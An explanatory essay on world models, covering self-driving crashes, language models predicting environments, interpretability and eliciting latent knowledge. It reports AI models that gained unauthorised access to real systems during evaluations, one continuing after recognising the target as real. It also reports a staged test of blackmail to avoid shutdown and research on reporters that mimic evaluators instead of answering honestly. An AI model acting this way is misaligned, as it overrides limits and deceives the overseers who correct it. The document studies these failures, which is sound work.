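After the crash, Volvo simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software had recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, but Thatcham Research in the UK also found in a track test that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before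 hitting it. Uber's car might therefore have avoided the collision, despite its late prediction, if it had braked differently.

The operator, the last safeguard, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

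The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to guard against their complacency, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In its findings, the agency treated the prediction error as a foreseeable limitation of an experimental system that Uber should have backed up with other safeguards.

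### San Francisco: a prediction that went unused

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and released a redacted version of the firm's analysis in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

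Cruise's system had the same main stages as Uber's, but it predicted paths with a deep-learning model that used the movement of tracked objects and the surrounding scene. Before the first collision, the system detected, labelled and tracked the woman correctly. She was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal and had passed through the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver was approaching.

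| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
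| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The predictions made 4.8 seconds before impact were good enough to warn of the Nissan's collision with the woman, but the planner only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's, not whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other. The corridor robot that looks only two moves ahead fails in a similar way, because its predictions are accurate but its planner doesn't use them correctly.

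Investigators disagree about whether a better system would have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. It also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop.

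Koopman (2024) disputes parts of this account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. By Exponent's calculation, the car would have stopped in time if its software had commanded braking by 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in its lane. Koopman points out that the car instead sped up slightly. If it had begun braking when the Nissan hit her, 2.1 seconds before she landed, it would have had time to spare. Exponent's doubt that the collision was avoidable is therefore hard to reconcile with its figures, unless the software needed more than two seconds to react.

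Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while the woman was still crossing its lane. During those 2.6 seconds, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but relying on it left the car less time to respond to anything unexpected. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to keep the pedestrian safe.

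### A frontal collision taken for a side impact

The most damaging error came after the car hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's recall notice, published by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, a collision detection system determined whether the car stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic. The response depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

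This system located an impact using the last tracking data from just before it. According to Exponent, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the relevant lidar sensors at that moment, and they detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

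The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere to go. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, which led the planner to reject the place where the car had stopped. The car started moving again after about a twentieth of a second.

Cruise's software responded wrongly because it had the wrong position for the woman. Its label for her had also become unreliable after the Nissan hit her. Intermittent labels had contributed to the Tempe crash, but the unreliable label did not affect this decision, because Cruise's engineers had designed the software to treat every object that was not a vehicle as a person after a collision.

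That mistake was about the present, not a failed prediction. The car then pulled over under a rule that Cruise's engineers had chosen. Koopman argues that it should have waited for its remote assistants. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move promptly because people had criticised the company for stranded cars that blocked traffic.

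The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet. The software had not recognised that there was a person underneath. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them.

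Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. The components worked as designed, but the design did not cover this situation. The recall of 950 cars addressed only what a car does after a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes Cruise's assurance that the car would have stayed where it was with the new software. The document does not mention any change to make the software consider a collision between two other road users. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

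### What outsiders could find out

Exponent's engineers could replay the incident frame by frame and see what the car had detected and predicted at each moment. The public version of their analysis leaves out most of this. It states that when the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was not predicting that either would enter its path. It doesn't give the probabilities the learned model assigned to other outcomes, or explain how the system weighed the evidence about where the impact occurred. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model failed to predict the danger or predicted it as a possibility that the planner ignored.

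Cruise also gave an incomplete account of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the company's conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the findings Cruise published, its representatives played or tried to play a full video in those meetings but did not mention the dragging. They also say that connection problems in three meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw only a video that ended before the car moved again. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

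The dragging was visible on video and anyone could have understood it, so latent states had nothing to do with this part of the confusion. How hard a failure is to understand depends partly on who has the records and what they choose to release.

### Phoenix: two cars and one towed truck

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards, angled across two lanes, when a driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it said its cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions.

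The direction a vehicle points is normally good evidence of where it will go next, but a towed vehicle goes wherever the tow truck takes it. A system can label the pickup correctly as a vehicle and measure its position exactly, and still predict the wrong path if it predicts the pickup's motion as it would any other vehicle's. The system has to represent the connection between the two trucks because their movements, like those of the Nissan and the woman in San Francisco, can't be predicted separately.

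The second collision also illustrates a risk of running one world model in many cars. Two cars with the same software would likely have made the same wrong prediction about where the truck was going, while two human drivers might have guessed differently. A mistake that is rare for one car can therefore recur whenever another car meets the same situation.

### Crash records

These crashes do not show how often such failures happen. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. NHTSA examined 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with a pedestrian. The car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five collisions, three of which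 caused injuries.

Both companies supplied their own figures, and Cruise identified which of its reports were relevant. The totals also don't account for how many miles the cars drove. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require that mileage and the rate at which people crash on similar roads at similar times of day.

Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the cars on the road after the San Francisco crash by calling the crash extremely rare and citing the company's overall safety record. A good overall record is relevant to whether a fleet should operate, but it doesn't show where the cars' predictions are wrong. KataGo won almost all its games before anyone attacked its ring-shaped groups of stones. None of Uber's 37 earlier incidents was a collision with a pedestrian, so nothing in that record showed that the software assigned no goal to people crossing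 away from a crosswalk.

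## Language-model agents as predictors of their environment

A language model can predict what happens next by describing it in words, whereas the cars in Tempe and San Francisco predicted positions and paths. Given a description of a kitchen and the action "open the fridge", the model can write what someone would then see. People can read the prediction without a probe or a decoder, but they may still miss a mistake, because the text may not mention the fact that the model got wrong.

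### Cooling a cup

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of one. To use it as a world model, an engineer gives it a description of the starting situation, the actions so far with their results, and a new action, and the model writes the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, express this as

W(S₀, A₁, S₁, …, A_{n−1}, S_{n−1}, A_n) = (S_n, R_n).

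Each S is a text that describes what the agent observes, and each A is an action. R is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A second language model usually acts as the agent, reading the latest text and choosing the next action.

The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* mentions the household task of cooling a cup and putting it in a coffee machine. Suppose the cup starts in a closed cabinet.

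| Action | Text the model should write | Fact it has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | The cabinet is open and contains a cup | What was behind the door |
| Take the cup | The agent picks up the cup | The cabinet is now empty |
| Cool the cup in the fridge | The agent cools the cup | The cup is cold |
| Put the cup in the coffee machine | The agent puts the cup in the machine | The task is complete, so R = 1 |

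If the agent skipped the fridge, the final text would be the same, but R should be 0. The model can get R right only by using the earlier steps, because the final text doesn't show whether the cup is cold.

The first step raises a different problem. The agent can't see into a closed cabinet, so a world model that has only the agent's observations can't determine what is inside. In the household environment, Li and colleagues therefore gave the world model a full description of the starting state, including things the agent had not yet seen.

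### Accuracy in five environments

Li and colleagues tested language models in five text environments. ALFWorld contains household tasks, SciWorld simulates a laboratory, and TextWorld consists of exploration puzzles. In WebShop, an agent looks for a product that matches a description. Each test in StableToolBench consists of one call to a software tool.

The researchers first prompted seven existing models, with and without three worked examples. They then fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on recorded interactions. GPT-4o was the agent in the recordings for the first four environments, and the researchers kept its failures as well as its successes. They counted a prediction as correct only if both the text and R exactly matched the real result.

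| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

With three examples, Claude did best of the prompted models in the first three environments. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in WebShop, at 66.1%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help.

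Exact matching probably exaggerates the benefit of fine-tuning. A prompted model scores zero if it predicts the right outcome but words it differently from the environment, whereas a fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples of the environment's phrasing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the TextWorld scores are a lower bound for this reason. For StableToolBench, they also measured how many words the predicted and real texts shared. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored about 79% on this measure and the prompted models scored no more than 14%, so the prompted models' errors were not only in phrasing.

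### The consistency ratio

To find out whether longer rollouts were any use, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt each task inside the world model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the success rate of the same agent working in the real environment from the start:

consistency ratio = success rate of replayed actions / success rate in the real environment.

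In WebShop, for example, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4% of tasks when it used the real site. When the fine-tuned Qwen model simulated the site's responses and the researchers then replayed GPT-4o's actions on the real site, those actions succeeded in 16.5% of tasks, a ratio of 0.56. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

The shopping site was harder mainly because of its search results. The rules of a kitchen stay the same from one task to the next, but a model can't work out from a search query which products a particular shop has in stock. It has to invent a plausible list, and the agent may then choose a product that doesn't exist. When the researchers started the rollouts with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model could evidently predict the rest of the shopping trip well enough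 once it had those results.

Many of its mistakes must also have been harmless. If each prediction in WebShop has a 79% chance of being exactly right and the errors are independent, only 31% of five-step rollouts would contain no errors. A wrong product on a results page makes no difference if the agent never selects it.

A ratio close to 1 does not guarantee that the model is right about particular tasks, because the ratio compares overall rates, and the real and replayed successes could be on different tasks. It can also exceed 1. The ratio also leaves out how often the agent appeared to succeed inside the model. GPT-4o-mini solved every TextWorld task in the Qwen model, but only 69% of the same action sequences worked in the real game, compared with the 97% of tasks it solved when it played the real game directly. Like Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulator, the Qwen model predicted success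 for some behaviour that failed in the real environment.

Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to the training recordings, which came from a stronger agent that rarely made the same odd moves. In SciWorld, they compared a model trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's attempts with one trained on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents. With the mixed recordings, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although none of the recordings were its own. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the four agents, fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

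The researchers also used the world model to check purchases in WebShop, where buying a product is final and ends the task. Before each purchase, the agent used the model to predict whether it would succeed, and kept shopping if the prediction was no. With at most two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 it was only 25.6%. The researchers think repeated checks change the agent's behavior by altering the text it works from. GPT-5, which already succeeded in 51% of tasks, gained about 2 percentage points from two checks.

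### Errors that surface later

A check before an irreversible action helps only if the world model represents what could go wrong. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models consider such consequences when they write plans for a household robot. The benchmark contains a world model of a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. GPT-5.4 drafted their definitions from online cooking instructions, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects on the state of the kitchen.

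An immediate failure happens when an action's precondition isn't met, so the robot can't continue. For example, it might try to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure violates no precondition and produces no error message. Suppose a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action works, but the salad is unsafe to eat. Some latent failures can be fixed later, such as forgetting to salt a soup, but others, such as contaminating the salad, are irreversible.

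A program carries out each plan one action at a time and checks each action's preconditions. It also tracks changes that don't stop the plan. For example, if raw meat touches a cutting board, the program marks the board as contaminated, then does the same for the next food that touches the board. When the plan ends, the program looks for remaining hazards, such as uncooked contaminated food or a stove left on.

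Lu and colleagues gave six language models 100 cooking tasks averaging about 27 actions each. The table shows the percentage of plans with each result. A plan can contain several kinds of failure.

| Model | No failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 |
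| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 |

The immediate failures come partly from the simulator's rules. Its robot can hold only one object, and the models often told it to pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl. The latent failures are more worrying, because an agent can't rely on feedback to correct them. When GPT-5.4 received a report from the simulator after every action, a method called ReAct, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The reports didn't show the latent failures, and the extra actions the model took to recover from other mistakes gave it more chances to cause them.

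A different prompt instructed the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for broken preconditions and hazards, and revise the action if it found any. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 produced 54 plans without a failure, up from 13, and its latent failures fell to 0.34 per plan. Llama 3.3 still had at least one failure in every plan.

Lu and colleagues also tested the two halves of this prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Asking it only to track the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at 1.13. Asking it only to check for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55. GPT-5.4 could evidently recognise many of these hazards but did not take them into account until prompted to check for them.

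The benchmark can also miss hazards, because its program detects only those that its developers wrote into it. Uber's engineers had a similarly readable list of goals for pedestrians, but it did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

### What a fluent plan leaves out

A plan lists actions but doesn't state what the agent assumes about the world between them. In a kitchen robot's plan, the step "Cut the tomatoes on the board" reads the same whether the board is clean or has just had raw chicken on it. A reader who checks that each step makes sense will find nothing wrong, and may assume that the robot will wash the board because a careful cook would.

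The texts that language models learn from have the same gaps. Recipes seldom tell people to wash a dirty eggshell before cracking it, because their writers expect readers to know. A model that imitates recipes well will leave out such steps too, and the result will still look like a good recipe. Writing down the expected state after each action makes these gaps easier to see. If the plan includes the line "the board now has raw chicken juice on it", it is easier to notice that the board needs washing before anyone cuts tomatoes on it.

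An agent can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models at first treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as real in its written reasoning, but it continued in all four runs. In two of them, it reasoned that the target company must be part of the test. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic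 cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### Reading words inside the network

Investigators could follow these mistaken assumptions because the models had written them down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for ideas that a model uses without writing them down, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

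At each position in a text, a transformer has a list of activations, h, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a score for each token. The researchers measured how a small change in h at an earlier layer would affect the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

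The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J, a matrix of derivatives (known as a Jacobian) averaged over many texts, and converts the result into token scores in the usual way. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to use, now or later. The averaging separates ideas that the model could put into words in general from the effect of one particular sentence.

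Unlike a probe, the lens ranks the model's whole vocabulary, so it can reveal words that nobody expected. In one example, Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether Claude used this idea, the researchers swapped it for another. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of the direction for "spider", 0.5 units of the direction for "ant", and a remainder. The swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the remainder unchanged. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

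Swapping the intermediate idea, such as "ant", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "6", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The network therefore seems to use the idea to work out the answer, which is evidence against the possible objection that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the answer.

When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", that single swap changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They usually failed when the lens had shown the original idea only weakly, as it did with numbers.

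The lens can also show how a model represents its situation. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive is about to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which Claude wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Claude still did not attempt blackmail in most runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on treating the scenario as fiction.

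### What stays outside the words

About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once in the layers where the lens works. They never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a 90-question test, the researchers split the network's representation of the intermediate idea into the part the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest had the expected effect 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers kept that swap from affecting the readable part.

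Other abilities hardly depend on the readable part. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part of the network. When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network still represented the language correctly somewhere the swap had not changed.

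In another experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke lines in roughly the right place, which requires some count of the characters, but the lens showed no numbers. A swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Someone who used the lens only while Claude was writing might have concluded that it was not counting.

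The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but Claude could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, compares these abilities to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate steps in its own text. The SIMMER prompt that had the model write the state of the kitchen after each action may have helped in a similar way.

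Predicting what happens in a familiar environment may be another practised skill that makes little use of these words. The taxi network kept a running estimate of its position that was unrelated to any word, and a language model trained on 40,000 recorded attempts at household tasks could do something similar. Asking the model what it is keeping track of might bring the information into the readable part, as it did with the line width, but the answer might not be honest.

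Even when the relevant idea is in the readable part, the lens gives only a list of single tokens. While a model plans a salad, for example, the lens might show "chicken", "board" and "dirty", but not whether the model represents the board as dirty because of the chicken, or the chicken as dirty and the board as clean.

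## Asking a model what it knows: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Developers can also ask the model what it knows, since a sentence can express what a list of single tokens leaves out. The answer is useful only if it matches what the model represents, and developers can check this only for questions they can answer themselves. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to answer honestly even when developers cannot check its answers.

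### The vault, the camera and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI system controls the machinery in a building that protects a diamond. The system's world model, called the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and a camera's video so far, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, and the system carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

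Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video would show the diamond still in place. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the picture to work out that the camera would still show a diamond. A predictor that always predicts a diamond would also be right, but it would have no such knowledge to elicit. The problem therefore concerns predictors that do represent the theft.

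The simplest remedy is to train a reporter, a second output of the same network that takes the predictor's activations as input and answers questions in words. The reporter has to learn only from episodes that people understand well enough to label, and two very different reporters would fit those labels.

A direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's variables. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the building. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

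| Episode | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect picture and takes the diamond | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only on the last episode, and the training data can't include that episode with a correct label. If people mislabel some of the other episodes, the human simulator even fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

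### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any possible predictor, even an unlikely one, with which it would fail. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on current systems might stop working on more capable ones with little warning. A counterexample therefore shows that a remedy is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail in practice.

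One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the watcher thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this watcher will answer wrongly, but one that imitates a watcher who checks all 100 will answer correctly. This second reporter will pass every test that a human operator can set, yet still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but a network might learn such facts through training more efficiently than people and their assistants could discover them.

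Another remedy is that developers could penalise reporters for relying on results the predictor computes late. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show, so a direct translator can answer earlier than a human simulator, which needs the predicted video. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only then decides whether to take the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so a reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor has computed that people will believe the diamond is safe finishes before the direct translator and receives a smaller penalty.

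ARC then invited proposals from the public. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and paid out $274,000 for the best. One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's activations change only slightly. For example, ten thieves might each raise a screen in front of the camera, each faster than the last, until the tenth does it between two frames. The direct translator answers "no" throughout, but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes" at the tenth theft, although it is almost identical to the ninth. However, if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" could reverse a fact while barely changing the activations, and an honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly too.

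### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about training by feedback. They represent this training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the agent's decisions, the reward and facts about the environment. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. A fact that the developers can't observe is latent for them, so the reward can't depend on it directly. In the vault example, the reward can depend directly on the video but not on the diamond's location.

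Let Y be the diamond's location and o everything the reporter observes. An answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model. An answer is truthful if y is the real location. The two can differ, as when a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and makes an honest but false ruling in the remaining 1%. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough.

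They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the probabilities in the environment change. Their first theorem is that if evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, their more general name for the human simulator. For example, if a screen fools the evaluators in 2% of the training episodes, an honest reporter agrees with them in 98% of episodes and a simulator in all of them, so an agent that maximises agreement can't be honest.

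The other theorem, which gives the paper its title, assumes that the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Honest reporters and simulators then earn the same reward in training. A training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may therefore produce a simulator.

This result is weaker than the title suggests, because a method that can't guarantee honesty may still be likely to produce it. The result also doesn't cover methods that choose between reporters by examining their activations, or training that happens to favour the honest reporter, perhaps because that reporter is simpler. Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that the two reporters fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues add exact conditions, and show that predictable labelling errors make the outcome certain rather than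 possible.

They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the environment with the same variables, and that every question refers to one of those variables. They say this sets ontology mismatch aside. The lack of a guarantee therefore applies even when the agent's variables don't need to be translated into the developers' variables.

### Questions without a counterpart in the model

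A predictor might represent the vault as atoms, with no variable for "diamond" or "thief". The direct translator then needs a rule for recognising a diamond from the positions of atoms. This rule can be long, so penalising complicated reporters, another remedy that Christiano and colleagues consider, can fail. Suppose the human simulator needs 1,000 pages to describe how people draw conclusions from a video. The direct translator might need only 10 pages if the predictor represents whole objects, and the penalty would favour it. But if the predictor represents atoms and the translation takes 5,000 pages, the penalty favours the human simulator.

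The atoms determine whether the diamond is on its pedestal, however long the rule is, so the honest answer is clear. The honest answer is less clear if a thief has replaced a tenth of the diamond with glass. The predictor may represent every atom correctly, but people have never decided whether the result counts as "the diamond". Christiano and colleagues avoid such cases by asking only for correct answers to straightforward questions.

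The hardest case is a predictor whose variables don't determine the answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts events from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through society, without representing what any individual believes. If someone asks whether a particular guard trusts her employer, the honest answer may be that the system doesn't represent this. But a reporter trained on human labels has learned to give an answer, and the easiest one is what a person would expect to hear. The definition by Friedl and colleagues doesn't help here, because it requires the agent to have a probability for every possible answer. They leave open what honesty would mean without one.

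Christiano and colleagues expect real mismatches to be messier than either example, with internal computations that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. People could try to learn the model's concepts instead, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's, but that study relied on a program that could check every answer.

### Translating one set of features into another

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat translation as a problem in linear algebra. In their framework, a person's ontology is a list of features, such as "the robot grasped the ball", and the value of an episode is a weighted sum of them. The person's feedback is also a weighted sum, but of what she believes happened:

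value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

feedback = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

Here λ is how strongly each feature was really present, ε is how strongly she believes it was present, and R is how much she cares about it. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré cite, people approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knows that they believed the hand was holding the ball can attribute their approval to grasping rather than to placing a hand in front of a ball.

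The same approach applies to the vault. One night, the real diamond is on display for three hours and a copy for the next five. The owner sees only the video, believes the diamond was safe for all eight hours, and gives the system 16 points. A developer who treats this score as a rating of what really happened will reward the swap. If the developer instead accounts for the owner's false belief, they will infer that she values each safe hour at 2 points, so the night was worth 6 points for the three hours the diamond was safe.

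The developer doesn't know exactly which features the owner uses, but can substitute two others: the hours with the real diamond on display and the hours with a copy on display. In these features, the night is (3, 5) and her belief about it is (8, 0). Multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by 0 translates each pair into her single feature, hours of safety, and gives the correct values, 3 for the night and 8 for her belief. Lang and Forré prove that if such a linear translation exists and is compatible with the person's beliefs, the substitute features can represent any values and feedback that hers can.

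The developer still can't infer how the owner values copies. Her 16 points show that R₁ is 2, but R₂ could be anything, because she has never believed she was looking at a copy. If she recognises one on another night and gives no points for those hours, then R₂ is 0 and the first night is worth 6. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when, for example, the person's beliefs cover enough combinations of features to settle every value in this way. If a kind of tampering is beyond human understanding, the owner will never recognise it, so her points can't show how she values it.

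A linear translation may also not exist. Suppose the substitute features are "there is a stone on the pedestal" and "the stone is real", each either 0 or 1. The diamond is safe only if both are 1. A weighted sum that gives 0 when only one feature is 1 must give each feature a weight of 0, so it also gives 0 when both are 1. The translation would need a third feature that is 1 only when both of the others are.

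Lang and Forré suggest taking the substitute features from a large pretrained model. They note that this resembles using sparse autoencoders, networks that linearly translate a language model's activations into features that people can often interpret. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and the developer would still need to model what people believe when they see a given video. A human simulator computes those beliefs, so it could be useful as long as nobody mistakes its output for the truth.

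### Do capable models learn the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if people and machines tended to arrive at similar concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, predicts that they will, because some summaries are useful to any person or machine that makes predictions. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas contain nearly everything about its molecules that matters at a distance. If the hypothesis is right, a capable predictor should have something close to our concept of a diamond.

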